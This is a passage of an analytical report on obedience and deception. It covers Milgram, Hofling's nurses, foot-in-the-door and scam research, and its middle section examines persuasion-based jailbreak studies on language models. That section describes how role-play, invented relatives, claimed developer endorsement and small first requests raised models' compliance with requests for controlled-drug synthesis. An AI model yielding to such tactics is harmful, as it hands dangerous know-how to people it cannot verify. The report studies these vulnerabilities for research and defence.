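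Polish researchers have reported even higher rates. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people in one condition pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. An earlier Polish replication had a similar result, though Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* points out that critics can object to that replication's lower shock levels. A rate of 90 per cent at 150 volts is comparable with Milgram's 82.5 per cent at the same point, but it is weak evidence of how many people would have gone to 450 volts.

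### Two overdoses ordered by telephone

Telephone orders worked much better in a hospital. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues of 22 nurses who did not know they were being tested. A man rang each nurse at work, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and asked her to look for a drug called Astroten. The researchers had invented the drug and put sugar pills in the box. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams.

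Dr Smith told each nurse by telephone to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give drugs on a telephone order, and this drug was not on the ward's list of approved medicines. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give it, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

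In interviews afterwards, about half of those 21 said they had not noticed that the dose exceeded the limit printed on the box. The others had noticed but wrongly assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Both groups understood the order. They also said that telephone orders were common and that doctors became annoyed when nurses refused them, so many had probably broken the less serious rule against telephone orders knowingly.

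Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is weak, because most of them were students and none had a doctor waiting on the phone. But the Yale students had made a similar mistake, and so did 414 adults whom Mazzocco and colleagues asked about Milgram's experiment in 2025. Telling half of them that 65 per cent of Milgram's participants had obeyed did not significantly change their predictions about their own behaviour. Readers who are sure they would have hung up on Dr Smith or the restaurant caller are making the same kind of prediction.

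In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson telephoned another 18 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose, but they changed three features of the situation.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurse had never met | A real doctor whose name she knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium, a common sedative |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult them |
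| Nurses prepared to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few nurses, but the study can't show which change mattered most. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, make an order harder to refuse, so the other two changes are more likely explanations. Attitudes may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies.

A nurse who often gives Valium can recognise an overdose and tell the doctor what is wrong with the order. With Astroten, she had only the maximum dose on the label to cite against the doctor's instructions. A colleague who has not spoken to the caller can also give a second opinion, and the restaurant call ended after several employees had shared their doubts. The nurses in 1966 knew enough to refuse the order, but they had less to support them if the doctor argued.

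Working in a team does not always stop people from following a wrong order. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, 48 hospital teams had to resuscitate a child, and an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it. These teams tended to challenge the doctor poorly, and the actor tended to behave more hierarchically towards them. No child was at risk, but the participants were professionals doing familiar work.

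### Small first requests and 15-volt steps

Dr Smith asked for the whole overdose at once, whereas Milgram's experimenter had participants work up to 450 volts. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, even without an authority figure. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the household products. About 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of women who had not had the earlier call.

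In a second experiment, a researcher asked residents to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17 per cent of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half of those who had earlier been asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, even though the second request was on a different subject and came from a different person. Freedman and Fraser suggested that doing the first favour had led people to see themselves as the sort of person who agrees to such requests.

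Later studies rarely produced such large differences. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Beaman and colleagues combined the existing experiments and concluded that the effect was real but small. Nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect. In a 1999 review, Burger found that the technique works better when people carry out the first request than when they only agree to it.

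Milgram's participants complied with many small requests. The first three shocks were no stronger than the one they had felt themselves. Before the main test, the experimenter gave them a practice round in which seven wrong answers took them up to 105 volts. They then started the main test at 15 volts. By the time the learner pounded on the wall, a participant had given 20 shocks in the main test alone, each only slightly stronger than the last.

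In *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies* (1981), the psychologist Steven Gilbert argued that such gradual steps deprive people of an obvious place to stop. Someone who refuses to give 315 volts has to explain, at least to himself, why 300 was acceptable. The men's behaviour in the 1963 experiment fits this quite well. Of the 14 who refused to continue, nine gave their last shock at 300 or 315 volts, the two levels at which they heard the learner pounding. The pounding gave them a reason to stop that a small increase in voltage didn't. Nobody who went beyond 375 volts stopped before the end.

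Freedman and Fraser, like Milgram, led up to a large request through smaller ones. But they left days or weeks between requests and put no pressure on anyone, while Milgram's participants had only moments between shocks and an experimenter behind them telling them to go on. Milgram's main conditions all raised the shocks gradually, so comparing them can't show how much the small steps contributed to obedience. Measuring this would require a group whose experimenter asked for 450 volts at the start.

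Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tried to use the same wish for consistency to make people less obedient. They had some students write about the harm a patient could suffer if the students didn't speak up, and how they would prevent it, expecting this to make them see themselves as people who speak up. Each student then helped an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly tried and failed to insert a breathing tube into a dummy patient. The writing task made no significant difference to how many students challenged him.

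### Passwords, office keys and haste

Security researchers have tested similar tactics with requests that an attacker might make. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues used public pages on social networks to find out which students at Indiana University knew each other. They then sent students emails that seemed to come from a friend and linked to a page asking for their university password. Of the 487 students who received one, 72 per cent entered a valid password. In a comparison group of 94 students, who received the email from a stranger at the university, 16 per cent did.

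This is good evidence for the effect of a pretext, because the emails differed mainly in their sender. The students understood that they were typing in a password but were wrong about who had sent the link. The gap of 56 percentage points is unlikely to have arisen because the first group knew less about email than the second. However, the experiment took place in 2005, and both social networks and students may have become more cautious since.

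Bullée and colleagues (2015), in *The Persuasion and Security Awareness Experiment*, had 31 people visit 118 university employees in the Netherlands and ask for their office keys. About 62.5 per cent of employees who had received no warning handed them over, compared with 37 per cent of those who had received material about social engineering beforehand. A later telephone experiment by the same group suggests that warnings wear off quickly, since one given a week earlier helped but one given two weeks earlier did not.

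Half the visitors in the keys experiment also claimed authority, but this had no significant effect. That is surprising given Milgram's and Hofling's results, though a polite request for a key may not require much authority. The restaurant caller needed to pose as a policeman because a strip search is so far outside a manager's usual work. A high compliance rate, as in the keys experiment, does not always mean the tactic is powerful, since people in a workplace lend each other things all the time and usually get them back.

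Researchers have less evidence about urgency in face-to-face deception. Hofling's Dr Smith was in a desperate hurry, but the study had no comparison group in which the doctor was willing to wait. Milgram thought participants had too little time to reflect because the conflict arose within minutes, but he didn't test this by giving them a break.

The most direct evidence on time pressure comes from *Email Fraud*, in which Jones and colleagues (2019) asked 224 people to decide which emails were genuine and pressed some of them to answer faster. Those people made more mistakes. Because the experiment manipulated time pressure itself, it shows the effect more clearly than a case like Troy Hunt's, where the deadline came with jet lag and a convincing fake website. But the participants knew that some of the emails were fraudulent, and someone reading ordinary mail at work has less reason to be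 suspicious.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson tested how being in a hurry affects whether people help a stranger. They sent seminary students, who did not expect this test, across the grounds to give a talk, which for some was about the Good Samaritan. On the way, the students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Darley and Batson doubted that the hurried students were simply callous. They thought some may not have realised that the man needed help, while others felt torn between him and the researcher who was waiting for them.

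Pressure does not always increase compliance. In the breathing-tube experiment, Violato and colleagues made the task more demanding for some students by adding an actress who played the patient's distraught sister and kept asking questions. They expected the distraction to make these students challenge the doctor less often. According to Simply Psychology, they challenged him more often, and 38 of all 59 students challenged him. The sister may have distracted the students, but she was also a second person worried about the patient, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mental effort from that of having an ally. The students had also practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier.

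### What the participants understood

Milgram asked his participants afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, on a scale that went up to 14, "extremely painful". The average answer was 13.42. The experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused no permanent damage, and they were wrong about the purpose of the study and the learner's identity. But they understood the instruction, and most seem to have thought that they were hurting someone who wanted to stop. Some called the experiment senseless while continuing with it. Those who believed in the shocks and disapproved of giving them complied knowingly.

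It is less certain how many participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram wrote in 1963 that no participant suspected the shock machine was fake, and that with few exceptions they were convinced the situation was real. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, he reported a follow-up questionnaire in which only 56 per cent said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. Another 24 per cent said they had some doubts but thought he probably was.

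In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry and colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by one of Milgram's assistants. It compared what participants did with whether they later said they had believed the shocks were real. Those who said they had believed it were more likely to have stopped. Some of the most obedient participants may therefore have partly seen through the pretext, and if so, the 65 per cent figure overstates how many were willing to torture a stranger. But participants gave these answers after learning that the shocks were fake, and those who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts.

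Milgram's explanation changed. In 1963 he described a conflict between two deeply learned habits, avoiding harm to others and obeying legitimate authority. He also thought that participants might not see the full value of the research but could reasonably assume that the experimenter did. By 1974 he was describing an "agentic state", in which people still know what they are doing but see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. The nurses' interviews support the later explanation only weakly, because nobody asked them about responsibility.

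In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* and later work, the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research was worthwhile, rather than out of passive obedience. They call this engaged followership. One piece of evidence is that the experimenter's fourth reply, the only one that sounds like a plain order, was the least effective. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard it continued.

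That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter always gave the replies in the same order. Only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth, and they might have refused anything by then. Participants' explanations give the theory some further support. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) asked people why they had followed orders to give another participant real but tolerable shocks. They mentioned helping the research 31 times out of 70. Others said that following an order was normal, or that the pain was no worse than they would have accepted themselves.

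These explanations differ on why people obeyed, but all assume that they understood what the experimenter wanted. Some definitions of obedience assume this too. According to *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023), obedience typically involves a demand that the person sees as immoral, a feeling of conflict about it, and a decision to comply. Milgram's trembling participants fit this definition well, but the nurses who never noticed the overdose don't, because they felt no conflict about it.

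None of these researchers concluded that their participants were unable to understand what they were doing. Hofling and his colleagues came closest when they wrote that a doctor and a nurse should provide two professional intelligences to protect the patient, but that in their experiment one of the two was, for practical purposes, not functioning. They were describing how the nurses acted during a short telephone call, and did not suggest that the nurses were unable to read a label or recognise an overdose. Other psychologists have described everyday compliance as mindless, most famously after an experiment in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier.

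## Experiments that use persuasion on language models

A psychologist can use each volunteer only once in an experiment like Milgram's, because someone who knows the shocks are fake can no longer be tested fairly. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat a request hundreds of times and change one detail. The model's responses vary even when the request stays the same, because it picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Its compliance rate is therefore the share of conversations in which one model complied, whereas Milgram's 65 per cent was a share of people.

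### Seven principles and 126,000 conversations

In their 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues tested Cialdini's seven principles on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These were smaller, cheaper models in their families, but the researchers turned on each one's ability to write out some reasoning before responding. Every conversation contained a request for help making a regulated substance.

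The researchers started from the US government's lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals and grouped the substances by type. They tried every candidate in a pilot, excluded those that the models always refused or always explained, and drew one from each group. The final six were an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, two kinds of sedative and a chemical used to make other drugs.

Each principle had a persuasive prompt and a control prompt that left the principle out but was similar in length, tone and context. The experiment consisted of 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, or 126,000 in total.

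Newer models often give partial answers, so the researchers used three levels of compliance. A refusal counted as none, a response that named the ingredients but left out details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial, and one that included such details counted as full. Another language model scored the responses. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations. Their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.73, which is good but leaves room for errors in individual cases.

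Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent, counting partial compliance.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | With persuasion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | The model's sister asked, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | The user added that students commonly look for different methods | 57% | 76% | 19 |
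| Authority | A famous scientist asked, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | The request included a countdown to a restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out some notes by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |

All seven increases were statistically significant. Compliance also rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were significant. Commitment accounted for about a third of the overall effect, and the other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

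The effects also varied widely. Knowledge at Wharton reported that replacing the stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about the steroid from 6 to 66 per cent. Across all the models and substances, the same change raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average.

The researchers deliberately chose substances that the three models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so these percentages don't show how often the models help people make drugs. Choosing such substances is a sensible way to find out whether persuasion has any effect, but we can learn little from it about requests that models always refuse, which probably include many of the most dangerous ones.

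### The larger effect in 2025

Persuasion had a larger effect in an earlier version of the experiment. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, reported on 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that did not reason before responding. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated local anaesthetic. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

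That is a rise of 39 points, compared with 16 in 2026. The researchers had changed other things besides the model, so we can't conclude from the smaller rise that models had become less than half as persuadable.

The scoring changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the scoring model gave only a yes or no for whether GPT-4o mini had done what the user asked. A response that listed the ingredients without quantities counted towards the 51.3 per cent in 2026, but might have counted as a refusal in 2025.

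The researchers had also changed the prompts. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they tend to do the opposite, and compliance falls sharply. In 2025 the user told the model that it had 60 seconds to help. For the newer models, the researchers hid a countdown in a long list of dull technical details. The 16-point rise therefore came from prompts adapted to the newer models, and the old prompts would probably have been less effective.

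The requests were different too. Meincke and colleagues attribute the larger effect in 2025 partly to the insult, which they call an easier request. Their figures don't support this, because compliance rose by 39 percentage points for the insult and 38 for the anaesthetic. Even without persuasion, GPT-4o mini complied with the drug request more often than the insult request. The choice of request did still matter, because the average rise was only 28 points when the researchers tried three other insults and two other drugs on the same model.

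A pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same generation, makes a steady trend even harder to see. In 12 of 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o complied every time even without persuasion, and in another 10 it never complied at all. In the remaining combinations, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 per cent. The newer reasoning models showed a larger rise in 2026, in tests that also avoided requests that always or never succeeded.

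The researchers picked the 2026 substances because models sometimes explained them, so the similar starting points, 33.3 and 35.3 per cent, do not mean that models refused about as often in both years. Together, the two studies are good evidence that persuasion can affect several models, but they can't measure how quickly that effect is shrinking.

### What a matched control isolates

The 2025 study needed its controls, because without them flattery would have seemed to work almost every time. When the user asked for the anaesthetic recipe with no preamble, GPT-4o mini complied in 0.7 per cent of conversations. In the test of liking, the user praised the model, asked for a favour and then made the request, and compliance was 99.6 per cent. In the matched control, the user praised human beings instead, and compliance was 99.9 per cent. Something else in the friendly opening had therefore raised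 compliance, and flattering the model added nothing.

The 2026 authority prompts are carefully matched. In both, the model plays a chemistry student standing near Marie Curie and an unknown woman. The unknown woman asks how to make the substance in the control, and Curie asks in the persuasive version. Curie's name appears in both prompts, so merely mentioning a famous scientist can't explain the ten-point difference.

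However, a difference between two prompts can't show whether one of them raised compliance or the other lowered it. The control for commitment was the plain question, which succeeded 47 per cent of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all succeeded less often. On average, just asking for a recipe worked slightly better than the unity prompt, which mentioned a sister, and much better than flattery. The stranger in the unity control may have lowered compliance, which would account for part of the 22-point difference between the two unity prompts.

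Compliance in the seven controls ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, although the models and substances were the same in all of them. Differences in supposedly neutral wording therefore changed compliance by up to 38 percentage points, slightly more than the most effective principle did. A single neutral control would make the principles easier to compare. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which gave 20 models medical decisions under six forms of social pressure modelled on Milgram's experiments.

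The prompts for commitment were not closely matched. In the persuasive version, the model had already explained how to make a related substance before it got the real request, so the conversation contained an example of the kind of text the user wanted. A program trained to continue text might follow that example without anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

The reciprocity prompts partly test this explanation. In these, the user supplied instructions for a related substance, but compliance was only 31 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for commitment. A related recipe in the conversation was evidently not enough, and it seems to matter that the model had written the recipe itself, which is closer to what psychologists mean by commitment. But the prompts differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The 36-point rise is also much larger than the small average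 effect of the foot-in-the-door technique on people.

The test of reciprocity was weak for a different reason. The user did the model a favour in both versions, and only the amount of effort changed. The seven-point rise shows that a bigger favour worked slightly better than a smaller one, but not how much difference a favour makes compared with none.

Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on wording and they wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle. Repeating a pair 500 times with each model and substance shows very precisely how those models respond to those words, but much less about how they would respond to different wording, such as another appeal to authority. The 126,000 conversations also involved only three models, whereas Milgram's experiment tested 40 different people.

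A model can also comply without causing harm. In the 2025 study, the scoring model judged whether GPT-4o mini had told the user how to make the drug, but not whether the method would work. The insult was harmless and the user had asked for it, so a model that complied arguably made no mistake.

### How far the models were deceived

The restaurant caller convinced Donna Summers that she was talking to a real police officer. The Marie Curie prompt asks the model to imagine a scene, and the user never claims to be Curie, so her authority exists only within the role-play. Because the control is also role-play, the ten-point rise measures the effect of a character's fame in a scene that is already fictional. It doesn't measure whether a model believes someone who claims to be an official.

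The authority prompt from 2025 is more like the telephone call, although the user invoked somebody else's authority rather than his own. He claimed that a world-famous AI developer had assured him the model would help. The model had no way to check this claim about the real world. In the control, the assurance came from a man who knew nothing about AI. Compliance with the request for the anaesthetic recipe rose from 5 per cent in the control to 95 per cent with the developer's assurance.

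The bank clerk with the forged letter would have been right to pay if the letter had been genuine. Few of the 2026 prompts would justify compliance even if their claims were true. A sister has no more right to instructions for a controlled drug than a stranger does, a countdown does not make the instructions safer, and a sincere compliment is no better reason to provide them than an insincere one. Social proof is a partial exception, because a method that university courses commonly discuss is presumably less secret.

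False belief therefore explains little of the compliance in the 2026 study. As with the grandmother jailbreaks, the models may instead have misunderstood the requests or complied knowingly, and compliance rates alone can't show which. The models did notice the tactic in some conversations, since they named it in their written reasoning.

The urgency in these experiments also can't work as it does on people, because a line of text about a countdown doesn't take computing time away from a model. The line might lead the model to reason less, but only because of its meaning.

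Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured the request, but that citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits their theory that models learned these habits from human writing, which contains many examples of people following the crowd and very few of people following the opinions of AIs. The difference may depend on the model, though. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini insulted the user slightly more often when told that 92 per cent of language models had complied with such requests than when told that 8 per cent had.

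### Forty techniques and up to 400 attempts

Some earlier experiments did use outright lies. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), by Zeng, Lin and colleagues, lists 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups, drawn from psychology, marketing and other fields. The techniques include logical appeals, expert endorsement, foot-in-the-door, time pressure, threats and misrepresentation, which covers much of what this report calls pretexting. In one example, the user poses as a forensic expert who needs a harmful text for public safety work.

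The researchers trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using any technique on the list. They first tested the rewritten requests on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain versions of 42 requests. The researchers then sent it 33,600 rewritten versions and had GPT-4 score how harmful each response was from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a jailbreak. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, and succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time for some kinds of request. Threats were generally less effective.

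These prompts had no matched controls. A rewritten request could differ from the plain one in length, in tone and even in what it asked for. In one example, a demand for dangerous instructions becomes a request to understand how something works in order to prevent harm. Some such requests might succeed because they sound milder, whether or not they are persuasive. The later studies by Meincke and colleagues are better evidence that persuasion itself makes a difference.

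Zeng and colleagues are best known for a success rate of over 92 per cent on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. This figure is not comparable with the compliance rates in the other studies, because a request counted as a success if any of up to 400 attempts worked. For each of 50 harmful requests, they tried the 40 techniques one after another, each in a new conversation, and went through the list up to ten times, stopping when one worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 0.6 per cent would be enough to reach 92 per cent.

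Repeated attempts are still a realistic threat. The restaurant caller could hang up on a suspicious manager and ring another restaurant, where nobody had heard his story. An attacker can return to the same chatbot, because it usually has no access to the earlier conversation.

Zeng and colleagues also reported, on thin evidence, that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, since GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. They suggested that a more capable model understands persuasion better and therefore responds to it more. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) still repeats the finding. After three rounds of the 40 techniques, GPT-4 had complied with 44 of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 with 43. After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 had complied with one more request than GPT-4.

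Anthropic's models from the same period, Claude 1 and Claude 2, did not comply with any request in three rounds. The researchers thought this might be because Anthropic had trained them partly on feedback from another AI system. The differences between companies were much larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Conversational jailbreaks on the newest models

Developers now run their own tests with attackers that adapt to the conversation. This matters because a model that refuses a direct request may comply after a longer conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, harmful requests rarely produced harmful answers when researchers sent them to models directly, without the usual lead-up conversation.

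OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the additional safeguards that protect the public version of the model. One used a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to obtain help with biological, violent or cyber harm. In the other, an attacking model read each response and adjusted its strategy over several turns, as a con artist would. OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if Astra gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker was allowed. Zeng and colleagues applied the same standard to attacks, counting one as successful if any attempt worked.

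OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models in both tests. On jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, it says Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

Comparisons of this kind can make a new model look better than it is. In the system card's fixed tests, the attackers had written their prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. As a precaution, OpenAI got half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. The attackers in the multi-turn test were also new to Astra.

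The results for prompt injection are even better. Astra resisted it 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent, so failures fell from about one in 27 attempts to one in 480. The email that deceived ChatGPT in half of its trials in 2025 would probably do much worse now, though an average over many attacks doesn't show how well any one of them works. Even at a failure rate of 0.21 per cent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have roughly a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

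Anthropic's reports from the summer of 2026 describe less change. In June, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, although it gave fewer poor responses in a new test about elections. Anthropic had updated some of its multi-turn tests to keep up with attackers' methods, so similar results on a harder test could still mean some improvement.

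We can't tell from these reports which company's models are harder to manipulate. VentureBeat compared earlier reports from the two companies and found that they measured resistance differently. Anthropic, for example, gave success rates for an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts. The same model can look much weaker when an attacker gets 200 attempts instead of one.

OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its newest model is much harder to jailbreak than the one before it, but they come from the company that sells it. They also don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because an attacker that can change its strategy may succeed with a false title, a small first request or a method that con artists don't use. To find out whether Cialdini's principles still raise compliance, someone would have to try matched prompts on a model like Astra. The 2026 prompts already had to be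 subtler than the 60-second deadline, and new ones would probably need to be subtler still.

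## Whether people who know more are harder to deceive

Knowledge and intelligence don't always protect people from deception. Fraudsters have deceived a bank's chief executive, a psychologist who wrote a book about gullibility and the owner of a well-known security website. Most people would expect knowledgeable and intelligent people to be harder to deceive, just as OpenAI's newest model seems harder to manipulate than its older ones. To find out how often knowledge fails, researchers have to compare victims with people who resisted or ignored the same sort of approach.

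### Victims who knew the subject

*The psychology of scams* (2009) is one of the more thorough studies of this question. Lea, Fischer and Evans of the University of Exeter wrote it for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer protection agency. It covers scams sent to large numbers of strangers, such as fake lottery wins, miracle cures and get-rich-quick schemes, and reports that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam.

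That finding comes mainly from interviews, though the researchers thought their questionnaires supported it. They recruited 30 interviewees through advertisements, complaints to consumer services and an earlier questionnaire, and analysed the accounts of the 25 who had lost money. One victim was used to dealing with London stockbrokers and hadn't imagined the fraudulent firm would be any different. Another, who had worked in the industry for years, had no doubts about a pitch involving alternative fuel. A third knew a little about American racing stables and thought the offer sounded like something those stables did.

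The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. People who know a subject trust their first impression of an offer, then pay more attention to whatever supports it. Some victims also felt safe for reasons unrelated to expertise. One was not worried because the company had given an address and a telephone number.

But an investor mostly knows about investments, and the lie was about the seller. Knowing how to value a company does little to help someone tell whether the man on the phone owns any of its shares. The researchers also used software to count the words and ideas in 583 scam letters, emails and web pages. These relied most on signs of official authority and the prospect of a huge prize. Someone who has entered a hundred genuine prize draws may know the odds well and still fail to recognise a forged seal.

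### Careful readers and a £12 bet

The Exeter team gave one questionnaire to a volunteer panel and delivered another to people's homes to reach a more typical sample. Victims said they put more effort into analysing scam offers than non-victims did. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary, also titled *The psychology of scams*, the researchers thought this was probably because many non-victims throw such letters away with hardly a glance.

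Suppose 100 people receive the same letter and 80 throw it away unread. Ten read it quickly, and four of them send money. Ten read it carefully, and two of them send money. Careful reading halves the risk, yet the six victims put in more effort on average than the 94 others, most of whom never read the letter. The same could be true of knowledge. Someone who never buys shares knows little about them and is also unlikely to listen to a stranger selling them.

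So these comparisons don't show that studying an offer makes people easier to deceive. They also rely on self-reports, and people who have lost money may prefer to remember having thought hard about the offer.

Some interviewees had suspected a scam when they paid. One sent £12 in the hope of a prize of about £5,800, despite thinking "I know this is not going to happen". On those figures, paying would be a good bet for anyone who thought the prize had a better than one in 483 chance of being real. Someone 99 per cent sure that the letter was a fraud could still expect to gain £46 on average, so the mistake was to think the prize might be real at all.

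Other victims hid their decision from their families. One didn't tell her husband because he would probably have told her not to be a fool. Unlike Charlotte Cowles, whose callers told her to keep them secret, these victims chose secrecy themselves. The Office of Fair Trading report describes them as "in two minds" and suggests that they avoided other people's opinions because they already feared what they would hear. These victims were closer to complying knowingly than to simply holding a false belief.

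For their last study, the researchers posted 10,000 imitation prize letters with a questionnaire. Half went to a general mailing list and half to people who had entered postal lotteries. Recipients of one version saw at once that it was research, while the other version hid the explanation at first, so it looked like a real scam. The researchers received 422 usable replies to the first version and 525 to the second.

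People who knew from the start that it was research said they were more likely to respond when the prize was larger. Among those who first saw what looked like a real offer, the size of the prize made no overall difference. This suggests that people are poor at judging what would persuade them, which is another reason to be cautious about the interviews.

About 15 per cent of those who replied said they had responded to a scam before, and they were more willing than the others to respond to a new one. The researchers estimated that between 10 and 20 per cent of the population might be especially vulnerable. They did not think these people made bad decisions in general, and noted that some may have successful careers. However, fewer than one in ten people returned the questionnaire, and those who did may be unusually willing to answer strange letters.

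### Taking in a message and yielding to it

More intelligent people might sometimes be easier to influence for another reason. In the late 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire argued that a message influences a person only if they take it in, by paying attention and understanding it, and then yield to it. The chance of influence is the chance of taking in the message multiplied by the chance of then yielding to it. Intelligence raises the first chance but tends to lower the second, because an intelligent person is better at finding flaws.

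The table below uses invented numbers. It assumes that everyone has a 0.9 chance of taking in the simple message.

| Ability | Chance of taking in a complicated message | Chance of yielding after taking it in | Influence of the complicated message | Influence of a simple message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

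The complicated message has the most influence on the person in the middle, because the least able person usually misses the point and the most able person usually sees the flaw. In this example, the chance of taking in the message and the chance of then accepting it always add up to 1.2, so their product is largest when they are equal. Everyone is equally likely to take in the simple message, so its influence falls steadily as ability rises.

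The result also depends on how much ability helps people find the flaw. If the chance of yielding fell only from 0.9 to 0.8 and then 0.7, the complicated message would have an influence of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.63, and the most able person would be the easiest to persuade. This may be roughly what happened to the victim who had worked in the fuel industry. The victim could follow a pitch that might have confused other people, but had no special knowledge of the person making it. Zeng and colleagues used a similar idea to explain their results for GPT-4.

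In 1992 the psychologists Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's idea in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. They found that less intelligent people were easier to influence overall. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem, but there was no similar peak at moderate intelligence.

This doesn't refute McGuire, because his model predicts that when messages are easy to follow, as they may have been in many of the experiments, persuadability falls steadily as intelligence rises. But it means we shouldn't assume that people of middling intelligence are usually the easiest to persuade. It is also only indirect evidence about fraud because, unlike a fraud victim, someone who changes her opinion after hearing an argument may have been right to do so.

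### A false government agency in Chicago

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, used a method much closer to a real fraud. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and in its name contacted 644 people in and around Chicago who were already taking part in a long-term study of ageing. On average, the participants were nearly 86 years old and had 16 years of education.

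In the autumn of 2021, the researchers posted letters to all the participants and emailed some of them. A caller also tried twice to reach each person by phone. The false agency warned participants of suspicious activity on a file connected to their retirement and health benefits, and asked them to confirm their details. The researchers then sorted the participants by how they responded on the phone.

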